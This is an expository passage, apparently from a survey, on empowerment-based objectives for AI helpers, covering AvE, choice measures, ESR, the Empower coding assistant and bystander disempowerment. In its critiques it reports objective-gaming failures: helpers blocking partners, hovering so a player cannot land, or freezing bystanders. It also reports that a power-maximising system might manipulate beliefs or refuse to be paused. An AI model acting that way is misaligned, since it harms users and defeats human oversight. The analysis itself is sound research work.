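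*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) used empowerment to train helpers. In one example, a robot controls four doors and a person wants to go through door C. A robot that tries to infer the person's goal opens door B by mistake. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment opens both B and C. It leaves A closed because the person doesn't fit through it, and D closed because it leads to the same place as C.

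Their helper learns by ordinary reinforcement learning on the reward

$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}(s),$$

where the first term covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, and $c$ sets how much the human's empowerment counts.

Computing empowerment is slow when states are continuous, so Du and colleagues replaced it with a rough substitute. A program simulates several random sequences of actions from the current state and uses the variance of their end points as the score. They adapted this from *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), where Salge and colleagues counted the distinct states that simulated runs reached.

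Variance measures how far apart the end points are, not how many there are. If a person can get to only two places, 10 metres to the left and 10 metres to the right, the variance is 100. If they can get to nine places, a metre apart and centred on where they stand, it is about 6.7. Empowerment is higher in the second case, at 3.17 bits compared with 1 bit. Using variance as a substitute for empowerment also assumes that random noise is small and equally strong everywhere.

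The method also needs a simulator, because the program has to try out many futures from the same moment. That is easy in a video game. Developers would have to simulate the shop for a shopping assistant, and they would have to simulate the kitchen and the person in it for a household robot. After training, the policy runs without the simulations.

#### Blocks on a grid

The first test compared AvE with goal inference. A simulated person on a grid walks straight toward a goal, but heavy blocks stand in the way. The helper can see the person and the blocks but not the goal, and it can push a block to a neighbouring free space. In the harder version, the person starts in the centre with a block on each side. A trial fails if the person hasn't reached the goal after 1,000 steps.

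| Helper | Trials in which the person arrived | Average steps when they did |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from every space on the grid | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |
| Maximises the variance of random runs | 100% | 6.71 |
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 |

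Inference was as reliable as empowerment and nearly twice as fast when the list of goals was short and correct, but it failed about half the time when the list was wrong or very long. The average of 2.27 steps in the third row is low only because it leaves out the failures.

Those failures all happened because the helper pushed a block onto the true goal and then learned nothing more, since the person stopped beside the block and waited. This is partly a weakness of this inference method. Standing still next to a block is quite strong evidence of where someone wants to go, and a helper with a better model of people would use it. So the experiment shows that empowerment is safer than this kind of goal inference with a bad list, but not that it is safer than goal inference in general.

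#### Landing a spacecraft

Du and colleagues then tested AvE with 20 people in Lunar Lander, a difficult game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. A software copilot could override the player's commands. Its inputs were the craft's state and the player's last 20 commands, but not the positions of the flags. Each person played 50 rounds with a copilot trained with the variance bonus and 50 with one trained without it.

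People landed successfully in 33% of rounds with the bonus and 17% without it. The copilot had learned to slow and steady the craft, which makes it easier to land anywhere, although some participants noticed that they had less control over the side thrusters. Participants agreed more strongly that the AvE copilot had made parts of the task easier. They also rated their control higher, but the difference was not significant after Du and colleagues corrected for the number of questions.

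This is good evidence that the bonus helps real people, but it doesn't show that a helper can do without the partner's reward, because both copilots received a training reward for landing at the right place. The bonus was a small addition to that reward, with $c$ set to 0.001 after a search over values from 0.00001 to 10. When $c$ was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. A craft has more directions open to it in the air than after landing, so a large bonus rewards the copilot for never letting the player land.

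### Three measures of choice

*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) trains helpers to give a partner more choice without knowing the partner's goal. It uses three measures of choice. Here, $s_{t+n}$ is the partner's state $n$ steps from now, $\mathbf{a}$ is the helper's actions until then, and $\mu$ is the partner's policy.

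*Discrete choice* counts the states the partner might reach:

$$\text{DC}_n(s,\mathbf{a}) = \left|\{s' : P(s_{t+n}=s' \mid s_t=s,\, \mathbf{a}) > 0\}\right|.$$

*Entropic choice* also takes into account how likely the partner is to end up in each of them:

$$\text{EC}_n(s,\mathbf{a}) = H(s_{t+n} \mid s_t=s,\, \mathbf{a}) \le \log_2 \text{DC}_n(s,\mathbf{a}).$$

*Immediate choice* looks only at the partner's next action:

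$$\text{IC}(s) = -\sum_b \mu(b \mid s)\log_2 \mu(b \mid s).$$

It equals entropic choice for $n=1$ if each action leads deterministically to a different state, as moves on an open grid do. It takes by far the least computation because it doesn't simulate the future.

These formulas have to hold the helper's actions fixed. Otherwise, a helper could toss a coin, open door A on heads and door B on tails, and get credit for giving the partner two rooms. Averaged over the coin, the partner could end up in either room, so its entropic choice would be 1 bit, but after each toss it could enter only one. With the helper's action held fixed, the count is one room and the entropy is zero.

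Entropic choice equals empowerment if every action has only one possible result and the partner is equally likely to end up in each state it can reach. The term that empowerment subtracts for lack of control is then zero, and both measures equal the logarithm of discrete choice. But a partner with a goal is more likely to end up in some states than others. If it always goes to room A when it can, its entropic choice is zero whether the helper opens door A or clears both doorways. The measure therefore works best when the helper models the partner as exploring, rather than predicting its behaviour accurately.

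#### Doors, foraging and tag

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested their helpers in a gridworld, in level-based foraging and in a game of tag, all set up so that the partner needed help to succeed. The helpers did about as well as agents explicitly trained to cooperate, and sometimes better. So a helper can learn to open a door or keep pursuers away from its partner without being told that the partner wants either.

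In foraging and tag, though, the training program computed the helper's reward from the partner's policy. It could read the probability of each action the partner might take and use these to calculate the entropy. This requires less than knowing the partner's reward function, but nobody has these probabilities for a person.

An encoder and decoder like LIAM's could estimate the probabilities from behaviour. But a decoder also gives spread-out predictions before it has enough data on the partner. The helper would therefore get a high score for partners that are hard to predict, and could raise the score by making them harder to predict.

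Franzmeyer and colleagues also report a failure in which the helper blocked its partner's way into a dead end. This can happen if the helper's reward at every step is the number of cells its partner could reach within, say, three steps. For a partner that can move in four directions or stay put, that number is 25 on an open grid but only 4 at the end of a long corridor. If the partner's goal is at the far end of the corridor, the helper therefore earns the most reward by blocking the entrance.

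Looking further ahead reduces the problem, because with enough steps the partner could walk back out of the corridor, and blocking the entrance would only remove cells from the count. It doesn't help when reaching the goal is irreversible, as with the lander. Reaching a goal often uses up options. A shopper who buys a pair of shoes can no longer spend that money on another pair, so an assistant that counted options would have a reason to keep the shopper browsing.

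### The two doors again

In the two-door example, a choice-maximising helper counts the rooms its partner can reach. The partner can reach one room if the helper opens one door, and two if it clears both doorways. The helper therefore always clears both and earns 7, without needing to watch the partner.

A helper that infers the goal correctly does better, but its result depends on its model of how partners walk. The table shows what happens when the helper assumes 80% of steps go toward the partner's goal room but the true figure is different.

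| Steps that really go toward the wanted room | Infers after one step | Infers after three steps | Always clears both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 8.96 | 7 |
| 70% | 7 | 7.84 | 7 |
| 60% | 6 | 6.48 | 7 |
| 50% | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 20% | 2 | 1.04 | 7 |

After watching one step, inference does worse once the true figure falls below 70%, and after three steps, once it falls below about 64%. The last row is plausible because, if furniture blocks the direct routes, partners may have to set off toward room B to get to room A. Watching for longer then makes the inferring helper more confident and its results worse.

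The advantage of clearing both doorways also comes partly from the outcome table, which makes the slow option worth 7 to every partner. A partner in a hurry would do better with a door opened at random, but the choice-maximiser still clears both doorways because it counts the rooms the partner can reach and ignores how long it takes to reach them.

The helper accounts for delay only through $n$, the number of steps it looks ahead. Suppose clearing both doorways takes six steps and opening one door takes one. A helper that counts the rooms within the partner's reach after ten steps clears both doorways. If it looks only five steps ahead, clearing them gives the partner no rooms in time, so it opens a door at random. By choosing $n$, the designer guesses how long the partner is willing to wait, which depends on the partner's reward.

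### When a higher score is worse for the partner

Some ways of raising these scores don't help the partner at all. Imagine that the helper could install a turntable in the corridor that throws the partner into room A or room B at random, whatever the partner does. Compare this with clearing both doorways for a partner who goes to room A on 80% of days and to room B on the rest:

| Measure | Both doorways cleared | Turntable |
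|---|---|---|
| Discrete choice | 2 rooms | 2 rooms |
| Entropic choice | 0.72 bits | 1 bit |
| Empowerment | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Discrete choice gives the two the same score, and a helper that maximises entropic choice installs the turntable. Empowerment handles this case correctly because it subtracts the part of the outcome that the partner's actions don't control. AvE's variance score has the same weakness as entropic choice, since random throws spread out the end points as well as free movement does.

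Immediate choice has a related flaw, because its score can rise when the partner gets lost. A partner who knows the way might choose one of its five moves with probability 0.9 and each of the others with probability 0.025, for a score of 0.67 bits. If the helper takes down the signs and the partner starts wandering at random, the score rises to 2.32 bits, even though the partner has the same five moves available.

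A helper can also maximise a person's empowerment while leaving all of their possible goals out of reach, as Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) proved in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. In their example, the person has four possible goals and three steps. The helper can either make the goals available, or block them and connect a board of seven switches that affect nothing else. Connecting the switches gives the person more empowerment than making the goals available.

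With the board, the person can flip one of seven switches or none at each of three steps, which gives $3\log_2 8 = 9$ bits. With the goals available, the person can go to one of four goals at one of three moments, or to none, which gives 13 possible histories and 3.70 bits. The helper that hands over the board therefore scores higher. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count whole histories here, but counting only final states gives the same ranking, with 6 bits for the board and 2.32 for the goals.

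The gap grows without limit as the board gets larger. Under Turner and colleagues' measure of power, by contrast, a hundredth option adds almost nothing on average, and options that have no value under any plausible reward function add nothing. The example is less artificial than it looks, because an app can offer hundreds of settings that its users will never care about.

Empowerment is still a reasonable guide in less hostile settings. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also generated 50,000 random situations in which every outcome was a possible goal. They ranked the situations by empowerment and by how reliably the person could attain each goal. The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones.

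### Counting goals instead of states

The obvious repair is to count goals. Heitzig and Potham, in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), define a person's power as the capability to attain a wide variety of goals. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues write it, the measure is

$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C(s,g)^{\zeta},$$

where $C(s,g)$ is the probability that the person would attain goal $g$ if they were pursuing it, with later success counting for less. The exponent $\zeta$ is greater than 1, which favours reliable success over a gamble.

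With $\zeta = 2$ and no penalty for delay, clearing both doorways gives $\log_2(1+1) = 1$, opening one door gives $\log_2 1 = 0$, and the turntable gives $\log_2(0.25+0.25) = -1$. A board of useless switches gives minus infinity. Most partners would choose this ranking.

The drawback of this approach is that the designer has to supply a list of goals and a model of how the person would pursue each one. The model matters because people can't use options they don't know how to reach. Turner and colleagues point out that someone could in principle pick the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that person has the power to win the lottery.

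The penalty for delay also has to be set somehow. If each step of delay multiplies $C$ by 0.9, and clearing takes six steps while opening takes one, opening a single door scores −0.30 and clearing both scores −0.82. The helper would then open a door at random, which suits the partner in a hurry but not the patient one.

Heitzig and Potham also list possible side effects of maximising human power. The system might manipulate what people believe, or sometimes refuse to let them pause it. Such refusals follow quite naturally from the objective, since people can attain more goals with a capable assistant running than with it switched off.

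### People who want fewer options

Some people know they are better off with fewer options. Someone trying to stop gambling may ask an assistant to block betting sites for a month and to ignore any later request to unblock them. Every measure in this section would score the block as a loss, unless the designer had included "get through the month without gambling" among the goals. Similarly, a shopper who asks for running shoes would probably prefer three good suggestions to 3,000 search results.

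*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) describes a system that would offer people many options, but not an overwhelming number, and would consider carefully whether to offer harmful ones. This requires knowing how many options would overwhelm a particular person and which ones would harm them. Pages of shoes might delight one customer and drive another away, and a helper can only find out which by learning something about what the customer values.

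## Training helpers to increase the partner's influence

Empowerment includes influence that people could have but never use. A possible fix is to measure the influence people exert through what they actually do. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) call this *effective empowerment* in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, and train helpers to increase it without inferring the partner's goal.

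### Influence under the partner's actual policy

Write $\mu$ for the partner's policy and $\pi$ for the helper's. Effective empowerment is

$$\mathcal{E}(\mu,\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, I(b_t;\, s_+ \mid s_t)\right],$$

where $b_t$ is the partner's action at step $t$ and $s_+$ is the state a random number of steps later. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the average gap is about ten steps. The mutual information measures how much the partner's action helps to predict that later state. Ordinary empowerment would replace $\mu$ with whichever way of acting gives the highest value.

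Suppose both doorways in the two-door example are clear, and treat the partner's choice of room as a single action:

| Partner's habit | Empowerment | Effective empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Each room on half of days | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Room A on 80% of days | 1 bit | 0.72 bits |
| Room A every day | 1 bit | 0 bits |

In the last row, anyone could predict where the partner will end up without seeing its action, so the action carries no information. A helper that maximises effective empowerment therefore gains nothing by opening door A for this partner, even though that is all the partner needs. The measure suits a helper that meets many partners, or one partner whose goals vary, because their actions are harder to predict.

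Effective empowerment also depends on the agent's skill. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measured effective empowerment for agents moving around a small grid with movable boxes. When they removed the instruction to reason before acting, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits, although the grid offered the same possibilities.

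Measuring actual behaviour partly fixes the problem of the useless switches. In Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' example, someone who wants one of the four goals and ignores the switches has zero bits of effective empowerment with the board and 2 bits with the goals available. This reverses the ranking that empowerment gives. But if the same person idly flips switches at random, the board again gives up to 9 bits of effective empowerment.

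The change also makes the measure easier to estimate. Effective empowerment requires only records of the partner and helper acting together, whereas searching for the most influential way to act requires considering behaviour that has never been observed.

### ESR: three representations and a difference

Myers and colleagues' method is *ESR* (Empowerment via Successor Representations). It learns three neural networks, each of which outputs a list of numbers:

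- $\phi(s,a,b)$ represents the current state, the helper's action and the partner's action.
- $\phi'(s,a)$ represents the same moment without the partner's action.
- $\psi(s_+)$ represents a later state.

A *contrastive loss* trains the networks to match moments with the futures that followed them. The program takes $N$ moments from recorded play, each with a state that came later in the same episode. With $x_i$ for the representation of moment $i$ and $y_i$ for that of its future, training maximises

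$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{x_i \cdot y_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_i \cdot y_j}} + \log\frac{e^{x_i \cdot y_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j \cdot y_i}}\right].$$

The first fraction is the probability of picking the right future from the $N$ candidates for a given moment, and the second is the probability of picking the right moment for a given future. If the product is 2 for the correct future and 0 for each of three wrong ones, the first fraction is $e^2/(e^2+3)$, or about 0.71. The program does this calculation once with $\phi$ and once with $\phi'$.

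After enough training, $\phi \cdot \psi$ shows how much more likely a future is given both agents' actions than it is in general, on a logarithmic scale. $\phi' \cdot \psi$ shows the same given only the helper's action. Subtracting one from the other leaves the contribution of the partner's action, which becomes the helper's reward:

$$r = \big(\phi(s,a,b) - \phi'(s,a)\big)\cdot\psi(s_+) \approx \log\frac{P(s_+ \mid s,a,b)}{P(s_+ \mid s,a)} + \text{constant}.$$

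Suppose a partner faces two clear doorways and is equally likely to want either room. After it takes one step toward room A, the probability that it ends up there rises from 0.5 to 0.8. If it does end up there, the helper's reward is $\log_2(0.8/0.5) = 0.68$ bits, ignoring the constant. If it ends up in room B, the reward is −1.32 bits. The average is 0.28 bits. If a turntable sends the partner to a random room, the step doesn't change the probabilities, so the reward is always zero.

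Training repeats three steps:

1. The helper and the partner act together, and the program stores what happened.
2. The contrastive loss updates the three networks.
3. Reinforcement learning updates the helper's policy using the reward above.

ESR learns from ordinary play, whereas AvE runs many simulated futures from each state. ESR also accounts for effects beyond the current step, because reinforcement learning adds up future rewards. The helper did much worse when Myers and colleagues had it maximise only its immediate reward.

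ESR doesn't need a reward from the partner, even in training, but it must see the partner's actions and learn by trial and error with the partner present. A shopping assistant trained this way would have to make many clumsy attempts to help real customers or a good simulation of them.

### Does more influence mean more reward?

Myers and colleagues give a theorem that links the two:

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\,J.$$

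$J$ is the partner's average return over all the goals it might have, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. $\beta$ measures how reliably the partner chooses good actions, like $\alpha$ in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. Information is measured in nats (1.44 bits each). Rearranging the formula gives a minimum return of $(e/\beta)\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}$. With $\beta = 5$, raising effective empowerment from 0.25 to 1 nat would raise this minimum from 0.27 to 0.54. The actual return might not rise if it was already above 0.54.

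The theorem assumes that goals are spread uniformly over states, that every state is reachable, and that the horizon is long enough. The proof has three steps:

1. Far enough ahead, the partner's location no longer depends on its current state or action. It depends only on the two policies, and so on the partner's reward function.
2. An action therefore can't carry more information about the distant future than it carries about the reward function.
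3. If actions reveal a lot about the reward function, the partner must be choosing well-rewarded actions, so its return must be high.

The first assumption describes people poorly. A shopper is much more likely to want running shoes in their own size than in any other, and nobody wants to reach a page that failed to load. Myers and colleagues note that other distributions would need a correction that favours more likely goals. The designers would then have to know which goals are likely, which is part of what the method was meant to avoid.

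The theorem assumes reachability and takes the long-horizon limit. In that limit, a present action has no lasting effect on where the partner ends up, so the measure no longer captures the influence it was meant to capture. It reflects only how much the partner's actions reveal about its goal. The experiments used a discount factor of 0.9, which is far from that limit.

The third step of the proof also contains an error. This step relies only on how the partner chooses, so a small case can test it. Suppose one of ten actions has a reward of 1, the others have a reward of 0, and $\beta = 1$. The partner picks the rewarded action with probability $e/(e+9) = 0.232$. According to the proof's formula, the partner's choice can carry at most $(0.232/e)^2 = 0.007$ nats of information about which action is rewarded, but it actually carries 0.073 nats.

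A weaker inequality does hold for a single choice. The information is at most $\beta$ times the return the partner gains over choosing at random, which here is 0.132. Influence and return are therefore still connected, but by a different formula from the theorem's.

The theorem also assumes that the partner responds sensibly to whatever the helper does. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show what can happen otherwise. In their example, a person asks for whichever of two outcomes they want, and a system delivers it 90% of the time. The rest of the time, it fails in the same way for both. Suppose the outcomes are then swapped, so that asking for one delivers the other. If the person keeps asking as before, their requests still carry 0.9 bits of information about the outcome, but their success rate falls from 90% to zero. A person who notices the swap can compensate for it, which is why the theorem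 excludes this case.

A similar problem arises without any swap. If both doors in the two-door example stay shut, a partner who wants room A waits outside door A, and one who wants room B waits outside door B. The partner's choice still determines where it ends up, so it has the same 1 bit of influence as it would if it could get in. Opening the doors increases effective empowerment only if the partner can then do more things that lead to different futures.

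Song and colleagues tested the connection between influence and reward in language-model agents. They compared four models on simulated websites and found rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 between effective empowerment and reward in three of the four kinds of task. They found no clear relationship in the fourth, shopping, perhaps because the agents could reach the right pages but reasoned poorly about prices. The correlation across all four kinds was 0.39.

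Some high scores came from useless behaviour. In 40% of its attempts at tasks on a copy of Reddit, one model left for outside websites, which gave it many new states to visit but didn't advance the task. In retail customer-service tasks, smaller models invented various invalid commands and got different error messages back, so their actions had a measurable influence on what happened next. A helper trained on this measure could raise the score of an error-prone user by giving each mistake its own error message.

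### Moving blocks and making soup

Myers and colleagues first tested ESR on Du and colleagues' block-moving grid. With two blocks, ESR and AvE reached similar rewards, though ESR learned more slowly. With five, seven or ten blocks, ESR did significantly better than AvE, which did worse than a helper that moved at random. Methods that inferred the person's goal or reward also succeeded only in the easiest version.

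The next test was in three Overcooked kitchens, with a partner that imitated recorded human players. The table gives the average scores.

| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

ESR scored highest in every kitchen. In Cramped Room, it scored more than twice as much as reward inference and almost 18 times as much as AvE, but the random helper also beat both of those methods easily. ESR beat the random helper by between 21% and 40%. The comparison doesn't include a helper trained on the real score, so we can't tell how much of the possible help ESR provides.

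In one episode in Coordination Ring, the ESR helper waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although a second pot was already nearly full. This was not obviously the quickest way to make soup. Myers and colleagues interpret the helper's behaviour as following the human's lead, which makes the human's action matter more.

In these experiments, a program could estimate and increase effective empowerment in settings where AvE fails, and this usually helped the simulated humans it was paired with. No real people took part, so the results don't show that people would find such a helper useful.

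### Empower: writing up to the next decision

Ellis, who also worked on ESR, later applied effective empowerment to programming assistants. A common problem with these assistants is that they begin with a helpful suggestion and then continue past a decision that belonged to the programmer. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, train an assistant to write the predictable part and stop. Their method, *Empower*, needs only finished programs, with no ratings and no partner present:

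1. Cut a program at a random point.
2. Have a language model calculate the probability of each *token* (a short piece of text) that comes next in the program.
3. Multiply these probabilities together until the product falls below a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to write the text up to that point and then stop.

With $\ell_{1:n}$ for the text before the cut and $\hat\pi$ for the language model's probabilities, the length of the suggestion is

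$$i^* = \max\left\{i : -\log_2 \hat\pi(\ell_{n+1:n+i} \mid \ell_{1:n}) < \eta\right\}.$$

The threshold $\eta$ corresponds to a probability of $2^{-\eta}$. Suppose the next five tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.5. Their running products are 0.95, 0.86, 0.43, 0.09 and 0.04. With $\eta = 0.32$, the product has to stay above 0.80, so the assistant learns to write two tokens. With $\eta = 4$, the product only has to stay above 0.06, so the assistant learns to write four.

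The language model that calculates the probabilities is given the program so far but not the problem the program is meant to solve. It assigns a high probability to text that would come next in almost any program, but usually not to text that depends on the programmer's intention.

#### A study with programmers

Ellis and colleagues tested Empower with 18 people, each of whom worked on one of two Python problems. Participants spent 25 minutes without an assistant, then 15 minutes with each of two assistants in random order. One assistant was a small language model trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without this training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

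| Measure | Empower | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Empower made 38% fewer suggestions than the other assistant, and its acceptance rate was 31% higher. But people still rejected more than nine suggestions in ten. Judging from the numbers, they accepted about 17 from Empower and 21 from the other assistant. Empower's main advantage was that it interrupted less and left less to clean up. The difference in how relevant people found the suggestions could easily be due to chance.

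Any advantage Empower has over an untrained assistant could come from its stopping rule or just from learning to give short suggestions. The simulations are better for separating these effects because they include assistants trained to write a fixed or random number of tokens. A larger language model played the programmer. The next table gives the share of 554 programming problems that model solved with each kind of assistant, using the best version of each alternative to Empower.

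| Simulated programmer | Assistant model | Empower | Trained on other lengths | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Llama 8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 6.4% |
| Gemma | Qwen 8B | 17.8% | 10.1% | 9.2% |
| Gemma | Qwen 14B | 17.0% | 10.1% | 8.6% |
| Llama | Llama 8B | 28.2% | 11.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama | Qwen 8B | 21.8% | 16.7% | 19.8% |
| Llama | Qwen 14B | 24.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |

Empower scored highest in every simulation, but its two-point lead over the untrained Qwen 8B with the Llama programmer is within the margin of error. Choosing where to stop was clearly better than stopping after a set number of tokens. However, the simulated programmer had also written the programs in the training data, so the assistant had learned to predict the same model it was helping. The simulations also used a strict threshold of 0.32, while the study with people used 4.

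#### How much of this is empowerment?

Ellis and colleagues derive their rule from effective empowerment in three steps. They consider only the influence of the programmer's next token on the future text. They replace this influence with an upper limit, the entropy of the token:

$$I(\ell_{n+1};\, \ell^+ \mid \ell_{1:n}) \le H(\ell_{n+1} \mid \ell_{1:n}).$$

Finally, they estimate the entropy from the one token that the programmer actually wrote, using another model's probabilities.

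This supports half of the rule. Typing a predictable token gives the programmer little influence in this sense, so the assistant may as well write it. But an unpredictable token isn't necessarily an important decision. A programmer might call a variable "total" or "result", and the program would run the same either way.

A more accurate estimate wouldn't remove this problem. In Ellis and colleagues' formal model, text only accumulates, so every token the programmer types stays in all later versions of the program. The token's information about the future is therefore exactly its entropy. Naming a variable counts as much as choosing an algorithm if both are equally hard to predict.

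The rule adds up uncertainty over the whole suggestion, so it can also stop where there is no decision to make. If every token has a probability of 0.95, the assistant stops after four tokens at the strict threshold and after 54 at the loose one. Empower is therefore better described as a way to decide how far to trust a prediction than as a measure of a person's control over the future.

An action can be predictable and still matter a great deal. Ellis and colleagues suggest that assistants could automatically take actions that a person would predictably take anyway. A shopper who reaches the payment page nearly always confirms the purchase, but this may be the step they would least like an assistant to take on its own.

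Heitzig and Potham, in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, analyse a case where such a check is useful. A person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1%. Under their goal-based measure, the helper should ask for confirmation once, which raises the person's chance of getting what they want, adjusted for delay, from 0.89 to 0.96. A helper that maximises discounted empowerment obeys immediately, because that measure doesn't account for mistakes.

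### When helping one person limits another

An assistant that books meeting rooms for a manager gives the manager more options and leaves fewer for everyone else. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, study this effect on a *bystander*, someone affected by a helper that serves another person. The paper, which they revised in 2026, defines *bystander disempowerment* as

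$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi).$$

$J_B$ is the bystander's effective empowerment summed over a run, with later steps weighted less. The trained assistant's policy is $\pi$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy of a reference assistant in the same environment. The assistant disempowers the bystander if $D_B$ is positive.

Yang and colleagues give a condition under which the bystander must lose empowerment. An action is a trade-off if it increases the user's long-run empowerment and lowers the bystander's by at least $\delta$. Suppose the trained assistant takes $\eta$ more of these actions than the reference assistant, with later ones counting for less, and everything else it does differently raises the bystander's empowerment by at most $\varepsilon$. The bystander then has less empowerment than with the reference assistant if $\eta\delta > \varepsilon$. For example, five extra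 trade-offs that each remove 0.4 bits outweigh a gain of 1.5 bits. The result follows almost directly from the definitions, since $\varepsilon$ already includes every possible compensation. It does explain why the layout of a room isn't enough to predict the outcome, since a narrow passage harms the bystander only if the assistant has a reason to block it.

To find out how often this happens, Yang and colleagues generated 400 five-by-five grids with walls and movable boxes. A simulated user and a simulated bystander each walk to a goal, which then reappears somewhere else. The researchers trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to help the user reach an inferred goal. The table below gives the share of grids in which the bystander had less influence than with an assistant that acted at random.

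| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Pursues the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistant's objective made no significant difference when the assistant could move only nearby boxes, but it made a very large difference when the assistant had more power. An assistant pursuing one goal can ignore the rest of the grid, but one that doesn't know the user's goal has a reason to keep the whole grid open, which happens to help the bystander.

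Assistants that maximised empowerment disempowered the bystander less often when they could move any box than when they had to stand next to a box to move it. Yang and colleagues suggest that the more capable assistants had more ways to help the user without getting in anyone's way.

In the worst grids, some assistants pushed boxes toward the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal. Others built a narrow gap and stayed in it. When the bystander started trapped in a corner that the user never needed to visit, the assistant left it there. Assistants that could freeze the bystander did so whenever it tried to move near the user.

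Whether the trapped bystander counts as disempowered depends on the comparison. An assistant that moves boxes at random will sometimes free the bystander by luck, so leaving it trapped counts as disempowerment relative to that assistant. Compared with having no assistant, the bystander has lost nothing. The range of 27% to 96% therefore includes failures to help as well as harm.

The program's measure of influence also differs from the definition. It tries each possible first move and then simulates two more steps in which everyone, including the assistant, moves at random. It therefore can't detect influence that the bystander loses because the real assistant would block it. The random moves may also explain the low figure of 27%, since an assistant that expects the bystander to wander at random has less reason to freeze it.

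The grids aren't typical shared spaces either, because the generator surrounded every user with boxes. The experiment is good evidence that helping one person can unintentionally reduce another's influence, but it doesn't show how often this would happen in an office or a home.

### Sharing influence

The simplest remedy is to add the bystander's empowerment to the user's and train the assistant to maximise the sum. Yang and colleagues tried this in 110 grids where people had to fetch a key before they could enter their goal. The ordinary assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of the grids. The new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. Bystanders also reached their goals more often, but users reached theirs less often.

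Adding the two scores still allows one person to lose everything if the other gains enough. Suppose an assistant can leave the user with 3 bits and the bystander with 1, or the user with 5 and the bystander with none. The sum favours the second option, 5 to 4. Heitzig and Potham combine people's power in a way that protects those with the least:

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}.$$

$I_h$ is person $h$'s power, measured by the goals they could attain, and $\xi$ sets how much protection the least powerful get. With $\xi = 1$, the first option scores 0.68 and the second −0.04, so the assistant leaves the bystander their one bit. If two people have 1 bit each, no gain to one can make up for the other losing theirs. With $\xi = 2$, even unlimited gains to three people can't make up for such a loss.

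Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from axioms and analyse it in small examples, but they haven't yet tested it in larger environments or with people. The formula also treats the user and the bystander identically, which few buyers of a personal assistant would expect. If only one meeting room is left and a colleague has no other options, the manager's own assistant might leave it for the colleague.

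## Using one's own needs as a model of the partner's

A helper that maximises its partner's influence over what happens next has no reason to treat a starving partner differently from one that has just eaten if both have the same influence. People usually would treat them differently, partly because they know what hunger is like. Some researchers similarly have an agent assume that its partner is built like itself and use its own policy, rewards or bodily states to interpret what the partner does. Embeddings avoid this assumption but have to be learned from many partners.

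The assumption that partners resemble the helper can be weak or strong. Suppose the two-door helper has often walked to both rooms itself, and 80% of its steps went toward the room it wanted. If it assumes only that partners walk the way it does, it can work out their goals from their steps. If it also assumes that they share its preference for room A, it opens door A for everyone. That is worth 10 to partners who want room A and 0 to the rest, so it beats clearing both doorways only if more than 70% of partners want room A.

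### Self Other-Modeling

Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use the weaker version. In their method, *Self Other-Modeling* (SOM), an agent has one neural network $\pi(a \mid s, z_{\text{self}}, z_{\text{other}})$, which takes the state, the agent's own goal and its estimate of the partner's goal, and gives a probability for each action. To interpret the partner's action $b$, the agent runs the same network from the partner's position, with the two goals swapped, and looks for the goal that makes $b$ most probable:

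$$\max_{z}\; \log \pi(b \mid s_{\text{other}},\, z,\, z_{\text{self}}).$$

Each time the partner moves, the agent adjusts its estimate of the partner's goal in ten small steps, without changing the network. It then uses the most likely goal to choose its next action.

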